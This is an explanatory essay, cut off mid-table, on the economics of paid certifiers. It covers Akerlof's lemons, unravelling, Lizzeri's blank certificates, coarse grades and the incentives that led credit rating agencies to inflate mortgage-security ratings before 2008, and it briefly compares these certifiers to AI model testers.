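# Third-party certifiers, their incentives and the failure of credit ratings in 2008

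## What certifiers do, and how mortgage securities were rated

A third-party certifier examines a product and tells buyers about its quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes two examples. The Chicago Board of Trade started grading wheat in 1848, and in 1894 an association of American fire insurers founded the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical fittings for a fee. Credit rating agencies are certifiers for bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. An agency judges how likely the borrower is to repay and publishes its judgment as a letter grade.

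Many certifiers charge the seller they are judging. In the bond market this is called "issuer-pays", because the issuer, the company or trust that sells the bond, pays for its rating. This arrangement drew much of the blame after 2007 and 2008, when rating agencies downgraded tens of thousands of securities, many of them built from American home loans. AI developers now have a similar relationship with the organisations that test their models, since a developer often pays the tester or decides how much the tester may see.

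A certificate can fail buyers in several ways, which public debate tends to conflate. The certifier may publish something true but vague, such as "pass" when it knows the exact score (coarse disclosure). It may publish a verdict more favourable than its own evidence supports (rating inflation). The seller may collect verdicts from several certifiers and show buyers only the best one (rating shopping). Or the certifier may do honest work and still be wrong. Reformers who confuse these problems will probably choose the wrong remedy.

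### The buyer's problem

Economists call it asymmetric information when one side of a trade knows more than the other. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of the damage this does, using second-hand cars as the example. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, gives a simple numerical example. A good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. Selling either kind of car would therefore benefit both sides, but only the owner knows which kind it is. If half the cars are lemons, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $1,500. Owners of good cars will not accept that, so only lemons are offered for sale. Once buyers work this out, they will pay no more than $1,000. No good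 cars are sold, and the $400 benefit from each sale is lost. If only 40 per cent of the cars were lemons, the average value would be exactly $1,600, just enough for the good cars to sell.

In Akerlof's own model, no cars sell at all, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality, measured by a car's worth to its owner, is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a buyer values each car at one and a half times that amount. At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average car on sale is worth *p*/2 to its owner. It is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, which is less than the price, however high or low the price is.

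Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains such as hotels and restaurants, and licences and diplomas as ways that markets cope with uncertainty about quality. Most of these work because buyers eventually learn how good the product was. The owner of a car that breaks down can take it back to the dealer under warranty, and a restaurant that serves a bad meal loses a customer. But some goods have qualities that normal use does not reveal. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence" for these qualities, and goods that have them are now called credence goods. The classic example is the removal of an appendix, because a patient who recovers cannot tell from recovering whether the appendix was diseased. Dranove and Jin note that warranties are rare for professional services because customers have trouble judging the service even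 after they have had it.

The safety of a highly rated bond is hard to judge even after holding it for years. A bond that pays its interest for five years may have been safe, or it may have been risky but happened not to default, and the payments are the same either way. Highly rated bonds should default so rarely that an investor would need to observe a great many of them, through at least one bad recession, to learn from experience whether the ratings were reliable.

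### Why sellers might reveal everything, and why they often do not

The owner of a good car has an obvious incentive to prove its quality. Economists in the early 1980s showed that owners of much worse cars than one would expect have the same incentive.

Suppose that paintings, another of Autor's examples, vary in value to buyers, spread evenly from nothing to $150,000, and that any owner can get a free appraisal that buyers trust. With no appraisals, a buyer would pay the average, $75,000, so every owner with a painting worth more than that gets an appraisal. The remaining paintings are worth at most $75,000, and their average is $37,500. Owners of paintings worth more than $37,500 then get appraisals too, the average of the remainder falls to $18,750, and so on. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only at the worthless painting, whose owner has nothing to gain from an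 appraisal. Buyers can then conclude that any painting without an appraisal is worthless.

Even a seller with no competitors can have reason to disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller with a box of apples, who may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may hide facts about his product but not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to withhold nothing.

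On this argument, neither certifiers with discretion over what to publish nor laws that force disclosure would matter much. But many sellers do withhold information. Restaurants, in Dranove and Jin's example, have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until a regulation required it. The argument rests on many assumptions, two of which matter most for certifiers.

One is that proof costs nothing. Suppose the appraisal in Autor's example costs $5,000 and, as before, a buyer values a painting at one and a half times its worth to the owner. An owner who values a painting at $8,000 could sell it for $12,000 with an appraisal, but the $4,000 gain would not cover the fee. Owners will therefore appraise only paintings worth $10,000 or more to them. Cheaper paintings still do not sell, for the reason Akerlof gave. The lack of an appraisal no longer shows that a painting is worthless, because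 its owner may have decided that the gain from selling it would not cover the fee.

The other condition is that buyers can check what the seller tells them. A diamond's weight is easy to verify. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to test, and the detailed evidence behind it would take years of medical training to follow. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to tell that the salesman is holding something back. If buyers do not know how many tests a seller has run, they can infer little from a missing result. Milgrom also shows that when the buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer is not fooled, since he assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen, but he learns less than the salesman knows. These results assume a fairly shrewd buyer, and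 Dranove and Jin cite several models in which unravelling stalls because some customers pay no attention or draw naive conclusions from silence.

Certifiers are paid to fill these gaps. Even the free appraisal assumed an appraiser whom buyers trust. A specialist can examine a product once on behalf of thousands of buyers, interpret evidence they could not, and rate every seller on the same scale so that buyers can compare them. But the certifier may still not report fully or honestly, because it knows things the buyer does not and has its own commercial interests.

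### The rating agencies

John Moody published his first bond ratings in 1909. Poor's Publishing followed in 1916 and Standard Statistics in 1922. Those two companies merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's, or S&P. Fitch, the third large agency, began issuing ratings in 1924.

S&P and Fitch use a scale that starts at AAA and descends through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, for a borrower already in default. Plus and minus signs divide most of the grades further. Moody's uses slightly different symbols for the same scale (Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and so on). Each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and those below are speculative, or "junk". Ten notches separate AAA from BB+, the highest junk grade. A rating is an opinion about the risk that investors will not get what the borrower owes them, not about whether the bond's price is fair.

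Moody sold his ratings to the investors who used them. The economist Lawrence White told the US Senate banking committee in 2009 that this "investor pays" model was the industry's original one. The major agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s. Investors who have not paid can still learn the ratings, and Pagano and Volpin (2010), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, count this free-riding among the obstacles to returning to the old model. Unravelling may also make charging issuers attractive, because a seller without a certificate looks bad and so has a pressing reason to buy one. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find in a theoretical model that a certifier earns more by charging the seller than by charging the buyer.

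Soon after this change, in 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created the category of "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" and placed Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Financial regulators relied on these agencies' ratings in their rules for banks and other institutions, so a good rating was valuable to an issuer beyond the information it gave investors. In a history of the agencies for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, White finds that the SEC admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years. It published no criteria for admission and gave no reasons for its choices. By the end of 2000, mergers had absorbed all four of these firms, leaving only the original three. A few smaller firms gained recognition later, and three of them still charged investors in 2009, but in practice issuers of mortgage securities in 2006 dealt with Moody's, S&P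 or Fitch.

### How home loans became AAA bonds

A single home loan is an awkward investment because the return depends on whether one family pays, and the bank that made the loan knows far more about that family than an outside investor can. Securitization addresses these problems in two steps.

The first is pooling. A bank or other arranger puts thousands of loans into a trust, and the trust sells bonds that it repays out of the borrowers' monthly payments. A bond backed by a pool of home loans is a residential mortgage-backed security, or RMBS. Some loans will fail, but if they fail for separate reasons (one borrower loses a job, another divorces), the fraction that fails in a large pool should be fairly steady.

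The second is tranching. The trust sells several classes of bond, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. A pool of $100 million, for example, might have a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle or "mezzanine" tranche of $15 million and a bottom tranche of $5 million. If the pool loses $4 million, the holders of the bottom tranche bear all of it. If it loses $12 million, the bottom tranche loses all $5 million, the middle tranche loses $7 million, and the senior holders are still paid in full. The senior holders lose money only if the pool loses more than $20 million. If the trust recovers half of what it is owed on each failed loan by selling the house, more than 40 per cent of the loans would have to fail for that to happen.

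*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) describes the economist Peter DeMarzo's explanation of tranching, which builds on Akerlof's lemons problem. Investors fear that the bank is selling them its worst assets. Tranching concentrates most of the risk in the bottom tranches, so the value of the top tranches depends very little on what the bank knows and has not told investors. Investors therefore demand a smaller discount.

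Pagano and Volpin use GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, which Goldman Sachs arranged in 2006, as an example. The trust held 3,949 subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit records or thin paperwork) worth $881 million in total, or about $223,000 each. Five of its 17 tranches, making up almost 80 per cent of the money, were rated AAA. Nine mezzanine tranches were rated from AA+ down to BBB−, two more were rated BB+ and BB, and the bottom tranche was unrated and never offered to the public. The prospectus was 555 pages long, and about 20 of those pages described the loans. Only 52 per cent of the loans had full documents on the borrower's income and assets.

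Arrangers then repeated the procedure on its own products. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a tranched security whose pool can hold many kinds of debt, and the CDOs that matter here held mostly tranches of other mortgage securities. The whole chain looks like this:

> Home loans → a pool → RMBS tranches, with AAA at the top and an unrated slice at the bottom
>
> Tranches from many RMBS → a second pool → CDO tranches, again with AAA at the top and an unrated slice at the bottom

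Repayments go to the top of each stack first, and losses fall on the bottom first. In the CDOs whose contents Benmelech and Dlugosz could examine, RMBS and similar home-loan securities made up 70 per cent of the holdings on average. Another 19 per cent were tranches of other CDOs, which were also backed by home loans.

Worldwide sales of CDOs of all kinds rose from $157 billion in 2004 to $552 billion in 2006. Pagano and Volpin cite Fitch's count that 60 per cent of all structured products (the general name for pooled and tranched securities) had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate bond issues. S&P assured investors in 2007 that its ratings meant the same for structured products as for corporate bonds. Rating structured products had also become central to the agencies' business. Moody's earned 44 per cent of its 2006 revenue from it and 32 per cent from its traditional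 business of rating corporate bonds.

### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Benmelech and Dlugosz counted every cut Moody's made to its ratings of structured products. The number of cuts exceeds the number of tranches because Moody's cut the ratings of some tranches more than once in a year.

| Period | Tranches downgraded | Separate cuts | Average cut, in notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 737 | 874 | 2.5 |
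| 2006 | 885 | 986 | 2.5 |
| 2007 | 6,801 | 8,109 | 4.7 |
| January to September 2008 | 29,545 | 36,880 | 5.6 |

In total, 36,346 tranches were downgraded in under two years, and nearly a third of them had been rated AAA. Securities backed directly by first mortgages or home equity loans accounted for 64 per cent of the downgrades. In November 2007 alone, Moody's made about 2,000 downgrades, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, a drop that takes a bond from AAA into junk (Benmelech 2010). By early 2009, banks, insurers and other financial institutions around the world had written off about $520 billion, including $218 billion from CDOs built on other structured securities.

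## Why a monopoly certifier may reveal almost nothing

An honest certifier with no rivals can earn more from a certificate that conveys almost nothing than from an exact grade. Lizzeri (1999) showed how in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, and much of the later theory of paid certification changes one of his assumptions. His result seems to conflict with the unravelling argument, in which good sellers prove their quality until nothing stays hidden. Lizzeri's buyers are just as suspicious of a seller who proves nothing, but here the certifier can charge sellers a fee to avoid that suspicion.

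### The model

A seller owns one good and knows its quality, which buyers do not. A single certifier can find out the quality by testing. Events run in this order:

1. The certifier announces a fee, the same for every seller, and a disclosure rule, which fixes what it will publish for each quality it might find. It cannot go back on either.
2. The seller decides whether to pay for the test.
3. If the seller pays, the certifier tests the good and publishes what the rule prescribes. The seller cannot suppress the result.
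4. Buyers see the published result, or see that the seller skipped the test, and bid against each other until the price equals the good's average value to them, given what they have seen.

Suppose that a good's quality, measured by what an informed buyer would pay for it, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the seller has no use for the good. Without a certifier, every good sells for the average, 1/2.

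Suppose first that a certifier publishes the exact quality and charges 1/4. Only sellers in the top half will pay. Buyers therefore value an uncertified good at 1/4, the average of the bottom half, and a seller with quality of exactly 1/2 nets 1/4 whether or not it gets certified. The certifier collects 1/4 from half the sellers, or 1/8 per seller on average. No other fee raises more, because a fee of *f* attracts the sellers with quality above 2*f*, so revenue is *f*(1 − 2*f*), which peaks at *f* = 1/4.

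Now suppose the certifier charges 1/2 and publishes only that the seller took the test. If all sellers take it, buyers learn nothing from the certificate and pay the average value, 1/2. If a seller has no certificate, buyers assume that the good is worthless and bid nothing. Each seller therefore pays 1/2 for a certificate that raises the price from 0 to 1/2. A slightly lower fee would leave every seller a small gain. The certifier earns 1/2 per seller, four times as much as before, and takes the entire value of the goods.

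An exact grade is worth different amounts to different sellers. At the fee of 1/4, certification raises the price of a good of quality 0.9 by 0.65, but that of a good of quality 0.5 by only 0.25. A certifier that charges everyone the same fee can charge no more than the grade is worth to the customer who gains least from it. The blank certificate is worth 1/2 to every seller, so the certifier can charge them all the full 1/2.

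Only the certifier gains from this. All the goods would have sold at the same price without it. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, call monopoly certification of this kind "parasitic". Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, find more generally that in a model like Lizzeri's, the certifier cannot increase the total gains from trade when buyers care only about average value.

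But the certifier has not lied to anyone. Buyers pay 1/2 for goods that are worth 1/2 on average, and they know how little the certificate means because the certifier announced its rule in advance. A certificate that every seller gets also removes one motive for corruption. Pollrich and Wagner (2013) point out in *Opacity and Honest Certification* that no seller has a reason to bribe the certifier for it.

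### Why a pass mark appears

Some goods should not be sold because a buyer would be worse off with them even as a gift, such as an old boiler that costs more to remove than it is worth. If quality is spread evenly from −1 to 1, with negative values for such goods, the average good is worth 0. Giving every good a blank certificate is useless in this case, so the certifier has to keep out the goods with negative quality.

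If the pass mark is *k*, certified goods are worth (1 + *k*)/2 on average, and the certifier can charge that much. Uncertified goods have a negative average value, so nobody bids for them. A fraction (1 − *k*)/2 of sellers pass, so the certifier's revenue averaged over all sellers is (1 − *k*²)/4, which is highest when *k* is zero.

| Disclosure rule | Best fee | Share of sellers certified | Revenue per seller |
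|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at −1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Pass mark at 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Pass mark at 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Exact quality | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The pass mark at zero allows every worthwhile sale and blocks every harmful one, and the certifier again takes all the gains. Exact disclosure is worse even for society as a whole, because owners of goods with quality between 0 and 1/2 will not pay the fee, so those goods go unsold. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) quotes Lizzeri's statement that the certifier reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior". That amount is nothing when every good is worth selling, and one bit of information when some are not.

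### What buyers believe about a seller without a certificate

The blank certificate earns 1/2 only if buyers assume that a good without one is of the worst quality. This belief is less contrived than it sounds because, as Celik and Strausz note, it is correct if the only seller who goes without a certificate is the one with the worst good.

Buyers could also hold a different belief that proves correct. Suppose they expect an uncertified good to be of average quality and offer 1/2 for it. Then no seller has any reason to spend 1/2 on a blank certificate, so all goods go uncertified and their quality is indeed average. Economists call a self-confirming pattern like this an equilibrium, and the same fee and disclosure rule can have several. The calculation above assumed the one most profitable for the certifier. A certifier that cannot choose what buyers believe may prefer a scheme that earns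 it a reasonable profit in every equilibrium.

*How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) studies such a cautious certifier. The seller does not know the quality in advance, can take the test in private and can hide a bad score. These changes matter in themselves, because in Lizzeri's set-up a seller who did not know the quality could openly decline the test without giving buyers bad news, and the certifier would earn nothing.

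In the main example, an asset is worth either 0 or 1, with equal odds. Testing is free, and the certifier charges only for the right to publish the score. With a perfectly accurate test, the highest fee that owners of good assets are sure to pay is just under 1/2. At any higher fee, there is an equilibrium in which buyers pay 1/2 for an asset without a score, so the owner of a good asset would gain only 1/2 by publishing, less than the fee. Half the assets are good, so the certifier can count on an average of about 1/4 per asset.

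The certifier can guarantee itself more revenue by blurring the results. Suppose it adds a middle score of 3/4 and gives that score to a third of the good assets and a ninth of the worthless ones. The score is accurate in the sense that three quarters of the assets that receive it are good. More sellers now have a score worth publishing, and the guaranteed revenue rises to 5/18, or about 0.28. The best possible test has a continuous range of scores and guarantees about 0.32. The certifier still withholds information to make money, but its scores are quite informative.

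*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) studies a certifier that can sell its findings in separate pieces. Its example is a plot of land that is stable enough to build on with probability 3/4. Stable land is worth 1 and unstable land is worth 0. If an engineer offers a single report, the worst case for the engineer is that builders expect the owner not to buy it and pay 3/4 for unexamined land. An owner who secretly bought the report would then gain 1/4 if the news was good, which has probability 3/4. The engineer can therefore be sure of a sale only at a price below 3/16.

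Suppose instead that the land is unstable only if it has both sinkholes and loose soil, and that each is present with probability 1/2. The engineer can sell a sinkhole report and a soil report for just under 1/8 each. Whatever builders expect, an owner who has not bought both reports has a reason to buy one more, because one good report is enough to prove the land stable and the owner can hide a bad one. The engineer now earns about 1/4. As a certifier divides its findings into more and more pieces of the right kind, its guaranteed revenue rises towards a maximum, and in the limit buyers learn exactly what the asset is worth. This is the opposite of Lizzeri's conclusion, even though the certifier is just as intent on profit.

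These papers change the seller's knowledge and the secrecy of the test as well as the choice of equilibrium, so beliefs don't explain all of the difference. But Gan and Li (2024), in *Robust Pricing for Quality Disclosure*, keep the assumption that the seller knows the quality. They take the test as given and ask how a platform should charge for disclosing its results to maximize its guaranteed revenue. Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel report that the best pricing in that setting also leads to full revelation. Selling a blank certificate therefore seems to suit certifiers that are very sure how buyers will treat sellers without one.

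### What the seller knows, and what buyers do with the information

In the first example, every good would be sold whatever its quality, so buyers could use information about quality only to decide what to pay. But buyers can often do more with that information, for instance by buying more of a good they know to be of high quality.

Celik and Strausz study a market of this sort, in which the seller knows the odds that the product is high quality but not whether it is. These odds, θ, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In their example, a seller who convinces buyers that the odds are θ can earn θ². If the certifier offers one blank certificate at a price that attracts almost every seller, it earns 1/4. If it charges 3/8 instead, the weakest quarter of sellers stay away, but its earnings rise to 9/32.

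The certifier can earn even more by offering the same blank certificate at every price from 0 to 1 and letting buyers see which price the seller chose. A seller with odds θ pays θ², so buyers can work out θ from the payment and learn everything the seller knew, even though the certificate contains no test result. The certifier earns 1/3 on average. The seller is indifferent between the prices in this simple version, but Celik and Strausz show that slightly different menus make the seller strictly prefer the honest choice.

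They prove that a monopolist's most profitable menu can always reveal everything the seller privately knows. But it does not uncover all the new facts that testing could, even when testing is free. A more accurate test is worth most to strong sellers, who have good odds of a good result. If the certifier offers accurate tests cheaply to weak sellers, strong ones will want the same deal. To keep strong sellers paying more, the certifier gives at least some sellers a less accurate test than it could. In the example, the certifier does best by not testing at all. If certifiers behave this way, buyers should worry more about facts that nobody has looked for than about facts that the seller is hiding.

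### One fee for everyone, and sellers who might keep the good

The examples so far assumed that the seller had no use for the good, but in Akerlof's market a car was worth two thirds as much to its owner as to a buyer. Consider a certifier in that market, with the cars' values to buyers spread evenly from 0 to 1. A blank certificate now earns the certifier nothing, because all certified cars would sell at one price and the market would collapse as it did without the certifier. An exact grade at a flat fee of 1/6 attracts the owners of the better half of the cars. It earns the certifier an average of 1/12 per owner in the whole market, half of the 1/6 per owner that trade could gain if every car were sold.

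Pollrich and Strausz show that a certifier in such a market can collect the full gains in two ways. It can publish exact grades and charge more for a better grade, here a third of the car's value to the buyer. Or it can charge everyone a flat 1/6 and make its grades less reliable. In their flat-fee scheme, good cars always receive their true grade, while poor cars sometimes receive a good one at random. Buyers know the odds, so they pay less for good grades. The chance of a good grade gives even the owner of a poor car a reason to pay for the test.

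If a certifier announces the odds of a wreck getting a top grade and keeps to them, giving a wreck that grade isn't rating inflation, though an outsider would probably call it that. Buyers know the grade covers a mixture of cars that includes wrecks, and they price it accordingly. Whether a grade is vague or false depends on what the certifier has told buyers it means.

Stahl and Strausz take a similar view of Lizzeri's result. They argue that an uninformative certificate maximises profit only if the market already works as well as it can without one. They add that no other scheme earns as much in Lizzeri's model because the certifier cannot charge different prices for different certificates. They find that if it can, full disclosure always earns a certifier paid by sellers as much as any other scheme.

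Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, also study owners who may rather keep a good than sell it cheaply. These owners do not know the good's quality at first, can test it in private and can hide the result. Because each test costs the certifier at least a little, the certifier prefers to test only some of the goods.

Under their formulas, the certifier in Akerlof's market sells an exact test for 2/9, and three quarters of owners buy it. A third of these owners get a result below 1/3, hide it, and sell their cars uncertified, as does the quarter of owners who never took the test. Buyers pay 1/3 for an uncertified car, which is what such cars are worth on average. The certifier could earn the same revenue by charging 1/6 and testing every car, but would have to carry out a third more tests.

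A regulator who wanted buyers to be well informed would choose a vaguer test for this market, with a single grade for everything below 2/3 and exact figures above it. A car in the bottom grade would then be worth 1/3 on average, enough for the owner to sell it. Every owner would take the test at a fee of 1/6, and buyers' estimates would account for about 70 per cent of the variation in quality, compared with 56 per cent under the certifier's own choice. The more precise test leaves buyers less informed overall because its fee leaves many cars uncertified.

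### Sellers who choose their quality, and rival certifiers

Lizzeri took quality as given. If sellers can instead spend money to improve their goods before the test, a certificate that reveals nothing about quality gives them no reason to, because better goods sell for no more than worse ones. Soon no goods would be worth certifying, so the certifier has to reveal enough to make improvements profitable.

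Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a monopoly certifier improves quality in this case, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. In slides on the paper, McClure attributes the shortfall to sellers not keeping the full benefit of an improvement. The certifier can reach its highest profit with many combinations of fee and disclosure rule, from full disclosure to partial and noisy reports. The model therefore predicts that quality will be too low, but not how vague the certificates will be. *A monopolistic market for certification* (Albano and Lizzeri, 1997), an earlier version of the paper, compares the resulting quality with what a single dominant buyer would choose if it could set the terms of trade.

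Competition threatens the blank certificate too. A seller with quality 0.9 who pays 1/2 for a certificate worth 1/2 gains nothing. If a rival offered to publish the exact quality for a fee of 0.1, that seller would gain 0.8. As the best sellers leave, the average quality of those with the blank certificate falls, buyers pay less for goods that carry it, and the next-best sellers have a reason to leave as well. Lizzeri finds only that competition between certifiers "can lead to" full revelation. In his model, certifiers are honest and sellers cannot collect several verdicts and hide the bad ones, a practice that can make competition harmful.

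### Coarse grades that inform buyers better

A certifier with no interest in profit may also choose to be vague. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, consider a certifier whose only aim is to give the public accurate information, such as a charity that runs an environmental label. Certification is voluntary and takes the seller time and effort. Many sellers of middling goods will not apply if the certificate would show the public how middling their goods are.

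Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and certification costs 0.4. With exact grades, only sellers above 0.8 apply, and buyers know only that the rest are below 0.8. A pass mark at 1/2 attracts the whole top half, because passing raises a good's expected quality from 1/4 to 3/4. Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure the public's ignorance by the average squared gap between true quality and buyers' estimate of it. That figure is 0.043 with exact grades and 0.021 with pass or fail. A third scheme, which they call honors grading, gives exact grades above 0.8 and a plain pass from 0.4 to 0.8, and lowers the figure to 0.011.

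Whenever applying is costly, some form of coarse grading provably beats exact grading. Whether a simple pass-or-fail scheme is best depends on how quality is distributed. It can be best when good products are rare, because giving the top sellers a separate grade makes a plain pass less attractive, and the certifier then has to raise the pass mark to keep anyone applying for it.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen draw their evidence from environmental labels in rich countries. Of 174 voluntary labels, only 5 gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen concede that governments may prefer to make labels mandatory where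 quality is easy to measure. Still, the pattern is consistent with certifiers using vagueness to attract sellers.

Lizzeri's theory suggests that voluntary labels run for profit will be pass-or-fail. But a pass-or-fail label could come from a monopolist that wants to charge everyone the same fee or from a charity that wants as many applicants as possible, and the label alone does not show which. Requiring a certifier to publish exact scores could therefore backfire if sellers can opt out. The case for exact scores is much stronger if sellers have to take part.

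### Charging the buyer instead

Charging buyers instead of sellers may not fix these incentives. Stahl and Strausz compare the two arrangements in a market with only two levels of quality and a certifier that always reports truthfully, and they favour charging the seller.

When sellers pay for certification, the owner of a good product buys a certificate to prove its quality and the owner of a bad one does not, so buyers can tell the two apart without anyone testing the bad product. When buyers pay, they decide whether to test, so they can infer nothing about the seller from a missing certificate. The seller of a bad product sometimes asks the price of a good one and hopes that the buyer will not check. Buyers check only some of the time, so they sometimes pay too much.

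A certifier that sells reports to buyers has a reason to keep them uncertain, because they pay most for a report when they are least sure of a product's quality. For example, a product might be worth either $100 or $20 and sell for $60. A buyer who thinks the two values equally likely expects to break even if she buys without a report. With a report, she buys only if the product is good and gains $40 half the time, so she would pay up to $20 for the report. If she were already 90 per cent sure that the product was good, or 90 per cent sure that it was bad, the report would be worth only $4 to her. Stahl and Strausz find that a profit-seeking certifier sets its price so that sellers behave in ways that keep buyers uncertain.

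Certifiers that charge buyers less than a test costs are an exception. Consumer organisations that publish product tests and receive donations or public money may do more good by selling to buyers, who can keep sellers honest by checking only occasionally. More importantly, the comparison leaves out bribery and pressure from clients. Stahl and Strausz say that investors should pay for bond ratings if that problem is sufficiently worse when issuers pay. Their result means that switching to investor payment has a drawback, which the benefits would have to outweigh.

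### Rating agencies and the model

Lizzeri's model fits the rating agencies in some respects. There were few agencies, issuers paid them, and the issuer of a mortgage security knew more about the loans than investors did. But the agencies sold ratings on scales of around 20 steps, among the most detailed of any certifier, rather than blank certificates or simple passes.

Their fees may help to explain this. According to Pollrich and Strausz, agencies commonly charged higher fees for higher ratings before the crisis. A certifier with such fees has no need to be vague, because it can publish exact grades and charge more for better ones. Regulators have objected that such fees tempt an agency to inflate grades. Pollrich and Strausz leave that temptation out of their model, in which requiring certifiers to charge flat fees would make grades less informative and leave profits unchanged.

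Bond buyers also don't always assume the worst of an issuer without a rating. According to Asseyer and Weksler, only about half of American municipal bonds have a rating when they are sold. That looks more like their model, in which the certificate is so precise and expensive that many sellers go without it, than like Lizzeri's, in which almost every seller pays for one.

The rating scale had many steps, but most structured products, and most of the money in the GSAMP trust, had the same AAA grade. Investors who relied on the letters alone could not tell one AAA tranche from another. If Lizzeri's model applies to mortgage securities, it probably applies to the variety of risks within that grade. Its assumption that quality is fixed fits poorly, however, because arrangers chose the loans and the tranche sizes themselves. Since the grade covered a wide range of risks, an arranger had little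 reason to make a tranche safer than the grade required.

The model cannot explain the shock of 2007 and 2008. In the model, buyers know how vague a certificate is and pay accordingly. Some of their purchases turn out badly and others well, but a typical certified good is worth what they paid for it. Holders of AAA mortgage securities, however, believed they had bought something almost free of risk until the mass downgrades began. A true but imprecise grade would not mislead buyers this way, so either the agencies gave grades that their own evidence did not support, or the evidence was wrong.

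## When a paid certifier inflates its verdicts

The failure of a AAA bond does not by itself show what the rating agency did wrong. The agency may have known the bond was weak and rated it AAA anyway, or its analysts may have believed, on the evidence they had, that the bond was safe.

Suppose an agency's analysts conclude that a bond deserves an A. Publishing only "investment grade" would be coarse disclosure, while publishing AAA would be inflation. If the analysts had instead concluded that the bond deserved AAA because they misjudged where house prices were heading, publishing AAA would be an honest error. An investor who buys at the AAA price may lose the same amount either way, so telling error from inflation requires some knowledge of what the agency knew at the time.

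An inflated verdict can still turn out to be right. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) reports that the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in 2002 because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Much of the meat may have been safe, but the laboratory had no good grounds for saying so.

### When inflation pays

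A certifier that inflates a verdict gains something now and risks something later. Let *f* be the extra income that the favourable verdict brings, *q* the chance that buyers find out, and *L* the future income the certifier loses if they do. If it cares only about money, it inflates when

> *f* > *q* × *L*

If *f* = 1 and *L* = 20, exposure would cost the certifier twenty times what it gains from one inflated verdict. The certifier breaks even when the chance of exposure is 5 per cent. At 4 per cent, the expected loss is 0.8, so inflating the verdict is profitable. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2, which is more than the certifier gains.

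The gain *f* can differ from the certifier's fee, because a certifier that collects the same fee whatever it finds gains nothing directly from a favorable verdict. But *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reports that the SEC found in 2008 that a rating agency was typically paid only if it issued the rating. An agency that told an issuer its bond was weak could therefore go unpaid for its work.

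In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, the agency's test is imperfect, so an agency that gives a top rating to a bond that failed the test is exposed only if the bond is actually bad and then defaults. If the test is right 80 per cent of the time and bad bonds default 5 per cent of the time, the chance of exposure is 4 per cent. If bad bonds default 12.5 per cent of the time, the chance is 10 per cent. These are the two cases above, so a change in default rates alone can make an honest agency dishonest.

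The model also assumes that once a bond has defaulted, investors can always tell whether the agency lied. Bolton and his co-authors admit that this is somewhat extreme. If investors could tell only half the time, a 10 per cent chance of exposure would fall to 5 per cent, and the agency would have nothing to gain from honesty. Delay also helps the dishonest agency. If exposure takes five years and the agency discounts future income by 10 per cent a year, a loss of 20 counts as only 12.4 today, which raises the break-even chance of exposure from 5 to 8 per cent.

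### Fees high enough to be worth protecting

A certifier that expects little future income loses little if it is caught giving a false grade. Strausz works out how much future income it needs to stay honest in a market like Lizzeri's, where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the certifier publishes exact grades for a flat fee. A new seller arrives in each period, and buyers learn a good's true quality once they have used it. If they ever catch the certifier in a false grade, they permanently stop trusting it. Because a false grade is certain to be exposed, the certifier only has to compare the bribe with the future income it would lose.

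At a fee of 1/4, the bottom half of sellers again go without an honest certificate and sell their goods for 1/4. A false top grade would raise the price to 1, so any of these sellers would pay a bribe of up to 3/4 for one. The certifier's honest income averages 1/8 per period. It will turn down the bribe only if its whole future is worth at least six periods of that income today. The same calculation for other fees, assuming that testing costs nothing, gives:

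| Fee | Largest tempting bribe | Average honest income per period | Periods of income the future must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 11.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 6.0 |
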